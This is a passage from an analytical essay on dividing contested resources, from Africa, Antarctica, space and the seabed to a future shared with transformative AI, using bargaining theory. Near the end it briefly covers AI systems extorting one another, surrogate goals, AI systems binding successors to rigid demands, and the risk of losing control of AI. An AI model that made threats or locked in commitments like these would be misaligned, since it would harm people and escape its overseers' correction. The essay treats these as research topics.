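The signatories promised to look after the well-being of Africans and to help end slavery. But none of them stood to lose much if another broke these promises, and the people who would suffer had no way to enforce them. In the Congo, Leopold's officials and the companies he licensed took hostages and killed villagers to force others to collect rubber. Historians disagree about the death toll, but many put it in the millions. It took years of international campaigning to end Leopold's personal rule in 1908.

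Ethiopia did better because it could fight. In 1889, Italy used the Article 34 procedure to announce that it would handle Ethiopia's foreign relations, and most of the other powers accepted this. In 1896, Ethiopia's army defeated the Italians at Adwa. Italy then recognised the country's independence, and in 1897 Britain and France sent envoys to negotiate borders with its emperor.

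## What happened when powers agreed to suspend or forgo claims?

After the Second World War, new technology opened up Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed, and governments agreed not to divide them the way earlier powers had divided Africa. They suspended their claims in Antarctica and agreed to make none in space or on the seabed beyond national waters. A similar agreement about other stars, if it could last, would be an alternative to dividing them according to power.

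### Seven claims to Antarctica, and two countries that made none

By the 1950s, Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing and recognised nobody's claims, but each reserved the right to make a claim later. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, the US and Russia still maintain this "basis of claim".

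These nine countries, together with Belgium, Japan and South Africa, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on December 1, 1959. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of latitude 60°S.

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) lets every signatory keep its position on territorial claims. Australia did not give up its claim by signing, and the US did not give up its grounds for making one or agree to recognise Australia's. While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

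This removes the reason to hurry that states had in Africa under the Berlin rule of effective occupation. A base built in Antarctica after the treaty came into force in June 1961 has no legal effect on ownership. It could still matter if the treaty collapsed, because a country with an airfield and a thousand people on the ice would be in a stronger position than one with only a claim on paper.

Running a base can also give a country a vote on the rules for Antarctica. The 12 original signatories have a permanent right to attend the meetings that make these rules. A country that joins later has this right, known as consultative status, only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Every consultative country at the meeting must approve each rule, and by 2025 there were 29 such countries. So countries still compete for influence in Antarctica, but much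 of the money they spend on competing pays for science.

Any consultative country can send observers to any station at any time and fly over any part of the continent. All parties must give notice of their expeditions, stations and military personnel. The Soviet Union accepted these terms while resisting inspections on its own territory. Two of the claimants, Argentina and Britain, remained parties to the treaty despite fighting a war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area.

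### The ban on mining

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. In 1988, after years of negotiation, its consultative members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but Australia and France then refused to ratify it. In 1991 the members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol came into force in 1998.

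The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. The consultative countries can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can also call a review conference, where a change needs a majority that includes three quarters of the 26 countries that had consultative status in 1991. The change then takes effect only if three quarters of the current consultative countries ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group. The ban must also stay until binding rules on mining are in force.

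If the conference adopts a change and the change has not taken effect three years later, a country can leave the protocol by giving two years' notice. A country that wanted to mine would therefore have to wait until about 2053, and at least 20 of the 26 would first have to vote for a change. The delay gives the others plenty of time to respond to a slow build-up of drilling equipment. It would be little protection against a state that could seize what it wanted within a month and didn't care about leaving lawfully.

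### Nobody may own the Moon

Landry (2013), in *A Tragedy of the Anticommons*, recounts that after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, both superpowers made proposals about space that they expected the other to reject. In January 1958, the US proposed banning long-range missiles from passing through space. The US could strike deep into Soviet territory from foreign bases, whereas the Soviet Union had no such bases and relied on its missiles.

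In 1960, President Eisenhower proposed the Antarctic Treaty as a model for space, according to an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 partly followed that model. Article II forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, the Moon and planets included, whether they do it by declaring sovereignty, by using a place, by occupying it or in some other way. So a country can't acquire part of the Moon by building on it. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including every country with a major space programme.

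It is less clear who owns what a company digs up in space. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets Americans own and sell resources they extract there, and Luxembourg passed a similar one in 2017. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. According to Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025), some states and lawyers think such laws violate Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, while others would accept mining if the miners had to share the proceeds.

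The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle this by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promised that, when mining was about to become feasible, they would set up a system for sharing the benefits. By then they would probably know which countries could mine, so they would have lost the chance to agree while everyone was uncertain. Only a handful of countries ratified the agreement, none of them a major space power. Saudi Arabia joined and later withdrew.

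The US-led Artemis Accords, a set of voluntary principles from 2020, have attracted far more countries. They state that extracting resources does not in itself count as national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around activities on the Moon, which could come close to ownership if a zone covered the best ice in a crater. The number of signatories rose from 59 in December 2025 to 78 on October 28, 2026, when Vietnam signed (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). But Sandler points out that the Accords are not binding and leave out some major space powers, including China and Russia.

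### The seabed as common heritage

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares that the seabed beyond national waters and its minerals are the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim any of it, and a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine there.

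The original terms favoured countries that could not mine. An applicant had to propose two sites of equal value, so that the Authority could keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The Authority could require miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and governments had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Limits on production protected countries with mines on land.

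Landry explains why terms like these can discourage investment. Suppose 100 people own a field with oil under it and must share any oil equally, but whoever drills pays the whole cost. If a well costs 10 units, an owner will drill only if the oil is worth more than 1,000. Landry calls this a tragedy of the anticommons, a term from the legal scholar Michael Heller, and says it can be overcome if the prize is so large that even a small share repays the cost, or if the owners split the cost.

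Industrial countries also had an alternative to the convention. The US refused to sign it and issued seabed licences under its own 1980 law, and in 1984 it agreed with seven other industrial countries to avoid overlapping licences. Meanwhile, most of the countries ratifying the convention were developing countries, which lacked the money and technology to mine.

They accepted major changes in 1994. A new agreement removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It let groups of major consumers and investors block decisions in the Authority's council, and it reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy, the United States. The seabed remained common heritage in name, and the Authority kept the sites set aside for developing countries. This is roughly what bargaining theory predicts when one side can go ahead alone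 and the other cannot. The concessions also sacrificed little in the short run, since by then few people expected mining to begin soon. Most industrial countries joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention.

### The American order of 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to speed up seabed mining. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) describes the aim as leadership "both within and beyond national jurisdiction". In January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to Gibson Dunn's *US moves to reduce deep sea mining permit times* (2026).

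A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, used this procedure to apply to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of international seabed in the Pacific (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). It applied separately to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, which it estimates hold about a billion tonnes of nodules (*The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*). NOAA certified the exploration application in May, and conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the law required it to publish (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November, the company expected a decision on its mining application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company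 Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

The International Seabed Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, and its council delayed them again in July 2026 (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). The US never joined the treaty that created the Authority, so it is not breaking it. Its position is more like that of France, which never accepted the line that Spain and Portugal drew through the Atlantic.

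The US also held its first auction of seabed mineral leases on November 19, for two areas in its own waters off American Samoa. *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale* (Schuler, 2026) reports total bids of $6 million for 31.5 million acres, which was the minimum price and works out to about 19 cents an acre for 20-year leases. The leases don't yet allow mining, and a judge had ruled three days before the auction that part of the environmental review was unlawful, so the bidders may have bid low because of the legal risk. Even so, the price suggests that deep-sea minerals are still barely worth claiming.

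### Why did states hold back?

One explanation for these agreements is that there was little to take. This fits space especially well. The New Atlantis notes that economic development there seemed remote in the 1960s and that diplomats set the question aside. The explanation also fits Antarctica, where whales were the most valuable resource in 1959. The treaty did not restrict whaling, because Article VI protects every state's rights on the high seas.

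The causation may also run the other way. High costs seem to have held back investment in space and Antarctica more than the law has. Landry blames space law for the lack of investment, and the essay in The New Atlantis contrasts undeveloped Antarctica with the Arctic, where property rights are clearer and companies extract resources. But Antarctica's rock lies mostly under kilometres of ice, far from any market. Since 2015, American law has let space miners own what they extract, and a mining industry has not followed.

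A second explanation is that nobody knew who would gain. Landry quotes an account in which the superpowers banned appropriation in space so that neither could win an unforeseen advantage there. In the 1960s, either might have got there first. With the seabed, everyone could see which countries had the technology, and the seabed agreement was in trouble from the start. Uncertainty explains less about Antarctica, where the claimants knew what they wanted to keep and the treaty let them keep their claims.

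The danger of conflict encouraged restraint during the Cold War. A contest over military bases in Antarctica or on the Moon could have led to a confrontation between nuclear powers, and the harm would have far outweighed anything either place could then provide. Few people expected a war over seabed nodules, and states showed less restraint about them.

Inspection made the Antarctic Treaty easier to trust, but not every such agreement needs it. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's stations on the Moon, with notice and on a reciprocal basis, but doesn't provide for inspections in orbit. A ban on claiming territory needs little inspection because a secret claim to the Moon would be useless, but limits on what countries do there are harder to check.

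### Would those reasons still apply after transformative AI?

Self-replicating machines could make space worth far more than everything on Earth, which would remove the first reason for restraint. Forethought's model gives a sense of how much the others could replace it. Suppose two countries with 10 units each agree to leave space alone. If either breaks the agreement, they race, and the winner ends up with X units and the loser with 1. With logarithmic utility, a country with probability p of winning would rather race if

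X > 10^(1/p)

| Country's chance of winning | It prefers to race if the winner would end up with more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units |
| 75% | 22 units |
| 90% | 13 units |

When the odds are even, restraint holds until the winner could have 100 units, five times the 20 that the two countries own now. When one country has a 90% chance of winning, restraint breaks down once the winner could have 13 units, less than the two own now. Uncertainty about who would gain therefore makes restraint considerably easier to sustain, but the prize in Forethought's model is 10,000 units. At that size, only a country with less than a 25% chance of winning would prefer restraint. Two rivals can't both have a chance that low, but five equal powers could, since each would have a 20% chance.

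The damage from conflict could still deter countries if it grew with the prize. A country that lost everything it has today would lose only 10 units. A risk of losing control of AI, or of a war that ruined the future as well as the present, would deter them more. If catastrophe is no worse than losing, a country with a 50% chance of winning would choose restraint once it put the risk of catastrophe above 50%, while a leader with a 90% chance would do so only above 72%.

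Leaving space unused forever would also be a poor agreement. It would give each country 10 units, while an equal division would give each 5,000, so even cautious countries would want to replace the ban with a division. A temporary suspension makes more sense, to prevent a rush to claim space while they negotiate. But it should also pause the race for AI, because otherwise one country might win that race during the suspension and have no reason to renew it.

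Inspectors could probably see preparations for a large-scale departure, since rockets and factories on the Moon are hard to hide. But inspection is useful only while someone can still respond. A country that found an illegal mine in Antarctica would have years to object, whereas nobody could recall a probe travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so some proposals would put the means of enforcement on the probes themselves.

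### Do the agreements fail once the resource is worth taking?

Sceptics argue that such agreements last only while there is nothing worth taking. The seabed case gives this view some support, because the US began to press ahead alone once it saw the minerals as strategically important. But no country has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so the seabed agreement has not yet faced its hardest test.

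Antarctic fishing is a partial counterexample. Under a 1980 convention, the countries that fish there set catch limits for krill and other species by consensus. Poachers took large amounts of toothfish in the 1990s, but in 2025 the krill fishery closed early after boats reached the limit of 620,000 tonnes. So countries can restrain themselves over something valuable. Restraint is easier here because they can still fish within the limits, and because no country could use a krill harvest to take over the rest of the ocean.

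Geostationary orbit, above the equator, is another valuable resource. A satellite there stays above the same place on Earth, which makes it useful for communications, but the orbit has limited room. In 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory. Countries with satellites ignored these claims, and nobody owns any part of the orbit today. But for most satellites, the right to use a position and its radio frequencies goes to whoever files first with a UN agency and puts a satellite there by the deadline.

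In this case, the ban on ownership survived, and the benefits went mainly to those able to use the resource. American laws on seabed and space mining take the same approach. Both allow US companies to mine but state that the US claims no sovereignty over the places where they do so.

A country with transformative AI could do this on a far larger scale. It could surround the sun with solar collectors and capture most of the sun's energy, while saying it owned only the collectors and the power they produced. Its rivals would call this appropriation, but if they couldn't stop it, the country would get the same share as it would without the Outer Space Treaty.

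## Does the starting point have to be power?

So far, every division has started from what each side could get by racing, fighting or walking away. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a fair division can start there. One of their standard examples is a quarrel between two neighbours, Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. Each can hear the other through the wall. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used game theory to work out how they should share the evenings. In a later version of the example, their utilities are as follows:

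| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| Only Luke | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew | 4 | 10 |

Matthew would rather have both of them play than neither, while Luke, who minds the noise more, would rather have silence. Braithwaite's method uses an evening when both men play as the fallback. Either man would be better off if he stopped, but his neighbour would gain even more, so each keeps playing to avoid falling behind. The method then puts their gains on a common scale, on which a unit of Matthew's utility counts for 0.8 of a unit of Luke's, and gives them equal gains. Out of 43 evenings, Matthew gets 26 and Luke gets 17.

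Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, welcomed the attempt but doubted that the two men would accept the common scale, which Braithwaite had defended mostly with the geometry of a parabola. Nash's rule needs no such scale, but it is much worse for Luke. With the same fallback, it gives him one evening in 14 (7%), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. If silence were the fallback, it would give him 13 in 42 (31%).

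In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects that Matthew gets more evenings only because of his threat advantage. If Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's method would let him play as often as he liked. Rawls concludes that dividing things by threat advantage is not a conception of justice, and that the analysis needs a starting point morally acceptable in itself. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls says the same about political power and wealth.

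Rawls's alternative is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Binmore (2007) explains that a lottery might then seem to decide who gets which place, so nobody would want rules that abandon whoever comes last. Two states that reasoned this way would choose an even split. They might also choose one if they signed a deal before knowing who would lead, but in Rawls's thought experiment they only imagine not knowing. A leader that knows it is ahead can follow Rawls's reasoning, agree that an even split is fair, and still have no selfish reason to offer one.

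Barry (1979) thinks Braithwaite and his rivals should have divided opportunity rather than utility. If opportunity simply meant evenings, each musician might get half of them. If countries divided space by a rule of this kind, their shares wouldn't depend on how much each fears losing, which has mattered a great deal in the calculations so far.

### Buchanan's truce and Gauthier's proviso

The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier both tried to derive social rules from what self-interested people would agree to, but from different starting points. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan imagines people without laws who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing and guarding against theft. Eventually nobody can gain by changing this mix, and Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. Everyone could then gain by agreeing to disarm. But anyone who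 gets much less from the agreement than from conflict has a reason to break it and renegotiate, so the terms must stay fairly close to what conflict would produce. Buchanan accepts that if some people are much stronger than others, the contract could amount to slavery.

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) has people bargain from what they would have if everyone had respected a proviso, named after a similar condition in John Locke's theory of property. Under the proviso, nobody may improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. With two parties, Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains from cooperation is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

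Gauthier tells a story about masters who free their slaves to save the resources spent on controlling them. Suppose that under slavery the masters have 70 units, the slaves have 10, and guards and chains use up another 20. Starting from this distribution, the two groups could abolish slavery and split the savings equally, leaving the masters with 80 units and the former slaves with 20. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep handing over most of what they produce.

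Now suppose a leader is certain that it could take everything. In Forethought's model, each country has 10 units today and there will be 10,000 to divide. If both countries are indifferent to risk, the two approaches lead to these shares:

| Starting point | Leader | Trailing party |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, if seizing everything costs nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Buchanan, if seizing everything destroys a fifth of it | 90% | 10% |
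| Gauthier, if anyone may claim unowned stars | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Gauthier, if claiming them alone wrongs the others | 50% | 50% |

From Buchanan's starting point, the trailing party can get only part of what the leader saves by not fighting. From Gauthier's, it could get half of everything or almost nothing, depending on what counts as making it worse off. The leader clearly may not take its rival's 10 units. But nobody uses the stars today, so a leader that claimed them all would leave its rival with exactly what it has now. Without the leader, though, the rival would presumably have reached the stars itself in time, so the claim would deprive it of nearly everything. Gauthier seems to favour this second reading, because he compares each party's situation with what it would have been in the other's absence. But he also lets people keep what they produce by their own efforts, and the leader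 could point out that it built the AI that made the stars reachable.

Both approaches have trouble when one side is overwhelmingly strong. The weaker side can't reopen the contract, so Buchanan's concern about renegotiation protects only the leader. Anbarci and colleagues showed that starting from the likely result of a conflict also encourages both sides to arm before they talk. Gauthier argues that people benefit from being the kind who keep fair bargains, because others will want to cooperate with them. But a leader whose machines do all its work may not need anyone's cooperation. Gauthier acknowledges that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to offer.

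### Threats made only to win concessions

A party can also try to create a fallback that it wouldn't choose for its own sake. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, whereas an ordinary trade would have left both of them better off.

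*Convergence and Compromise* warns that threats like this could destroy much of the future's value, because some would fail and those who made them might then carry them out. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would do more harm than the other 99% could do good. Many moral views do give bad things more weight than good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce.

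The losses could be large even if nobody carried out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. A summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that groups could alter their values to make their threats credible, and that the future might end up worse than nothing. Forethought isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, and says it has not looked into the subject in depth. Researchers publish little about it, partly because publicity could encourage threats.

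### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

When the parties choose their threats, as in Nash's 1953 theory, they have an incentive to invent new ways of hurting people. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that a party could demand $500 for not using an option it doesn't care about, if the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid it.

To see how a rule could prevent this, suppose one country controls a dam and the country downstream can only offer it money.

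| What the upstream country does | Upstream gets | Downstream gets |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the dam for its own profit | 40 | 20 |
| Runs the dam for the benefit of both | 30 | 70 |
| Floods the valley | 35 | −45 |

Running the dam for both countries produces the largest total, 100 units. Under Nash's theory, the upstream country threatens a flood, because a flood would put it furthest ahead of its neighbour. It ends up with 90 units, compared with 60 if it had no way to flood the valley.

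Diffractor suggests using only fallbacks that each side would choose for its own benefit. Without a deal, the upstream country would run the dam for profit, so the fallback is 40 and 20. An equal split of the surplus then gives the upstream country 60 units, whether or not it can cause a flood. One reader of the post objected that parties would then have a reason to change their preferences before the talks. If the upstream country came to value flooding at 41 instead of 35, it would flood the valley without a deal, and its share would rise to 93.

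A later proposal, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), avoids this jump. In the dam example, the downstream country pays its neighbour just enough to match the best the neighbour could do on its own.

| Upstream country's share | Cannot flood | Values flooding at 35 | Values flooding at 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's theory of threats | 60 | 90 | 93 |
| Equal split from a realistic fallback | 60 | 60 | 93 |
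| ROSE value | 40 | 40 | 41 |

When both sides can act, the ROSE value is an average over who moves first. The first mover takes as much as it can while giving the other just enough to go along, and the second mover gets whatever else the two sides can gain by cooperating fully.

When two parties are simply dividing something, as in Forethought's model, the outcome without a deal matters under ROSE only because it limits how much each side can demand. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the trailing party gets 25.5% under ROSE, compared with 11.5% under Nash's rule. If the leader then threatens to leave a defeated rival with a hundredth of a unit instead of one, the trailing party's share falls to 7.8% under Nash's rule but hardly changes under ROSE. The odds still affect the ROSE share, which is only 3.3% if the leader's chance of winning is 99%.

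ROSE does not stop every threat. Under it, a party gains nothing from being able to harm someone no matter what that person does, but it can still gain from a threat to punish every response except surrender. The reward then depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how much the victim would suffer. Some bargaining problems also have more than one ROSE solution, so the parties may still have to bargain over which to use.

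*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) describes a rule with no fallback. Two Roman consuls, Caesar and Bibulus, each score a policy by the fraction of possible policies they like no better than it, and they choose the policy whose lower score is highest. If the possible policies were all the ways to divide 100 units, and each counted equally, they would choose an even split, however strong either was. But they would first have to agree on how to weight the possible policies, and a stronger party could dispute the weights instead of the split.

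### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

Another approach is to keep the starting point but try to make failed bargaining less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that discover oil in the desert between them. Each can either send troops to demand the desert or hold back.

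| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert and doesn't know what the expert will do. If both experts demand the desert, there is a war.

The parliaments could agree to give their experts different instructions. Each expert may send only an unarmed leader to demand the desert, but must choose as though two competing demands would still lead to a war worth −3. The experts face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both make demands, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

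In the equilibrium where both experts behave alike, each makes a demand a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. Each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't have to know these odds, because neither country can end up worse off as long as the experts play both versions the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because a Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Both parliaments must give the new instructions, since a country that still sent troops could take the desert from an unarmed rival.

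The stronger side gives up much less under this approach than under a new starting point, because whoever would have won the desert still wins it. But the approach does nothing for a trailing party that would have got very little. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives two more examples. AI systems could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or a developer could give an AI system a surrogate goal, an extra aim it cares about slightly more than its real one, such as preventing anyone from building a certain kind of metal sphere. Anyone trying to extort the system would then threaten to build the spheres, and carrying out the threat would do little real harm.

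The difficulty is that a party may demand more once a clash would harm it less. The Center on Long-Term Risk says others will join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. The parties might also prefer different safe improvements and end up bargaining over which to use. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé work out when each party would choose to take part. One of their conditions is that the parties can check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. This might be possible for AI systems, but nobody can inspect a government that way. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study simpler promises that others can check afterwards, including promises not to use certain options, which they call disarmament.

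### Why would the stronger party accept less than it can take?

A leader that could take 90 units has a reason to reject any starting point that doesn't reflect this. Some advocates of other starting points answer that the leader could commit to one before it knows that it will lead. This is probably the best answer, but it depends on enforcement that countries don't yet have. Early commitments can also cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either system can see the other's commitment.

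Norms might restrain a leader that has made no promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm if they believe enough others will follow it and expect them to follow it too. It also reports research by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showing that a norm of cooperation can survive if enough people will punish those who break it, even when punishing leaves them worse off. Other countries might be unable to punish a dominant leader, although its own voters, soldiers and engineers could refuse to help it. But punishment can sustain any norm, including one that lets the leader keep everything.

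Concern for others could also do a lot, even if it is weak. Suppose a leader is certain to win, has logarithmic utility and gives the trailing country's utility a weight of w compared with its own. The share it would most like to give away is

w / (1 + w)

If w is 0.1, the leader gives away about 9%, although bargaining would give the trailing country nothing. If w is 0.13, the leader gives away 11.5%, as much as Nash's rule gives a trailing country with a 10% chance of winning. But if the leader valued each extra unit as much as the last and counted its rival's units at a tenth of its own, it would keep everything. Forethought adds that a leader could almost fully satisfy some moral views with a small fraction of all resources. This helps only if someone with power cares about those views, which is less likely when few people hold power.

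Finally, imposed terms may not last, since the people who live under them have good reason to resist. In the example of the masters and slaves, control uses up 20 of the 100 units, so the masters would give up as many as 30 to people who cooperated willingly. But if automated guards did the same job for 1 unit, the masters would have 89 units without freeing anyone and would concede at most 11.
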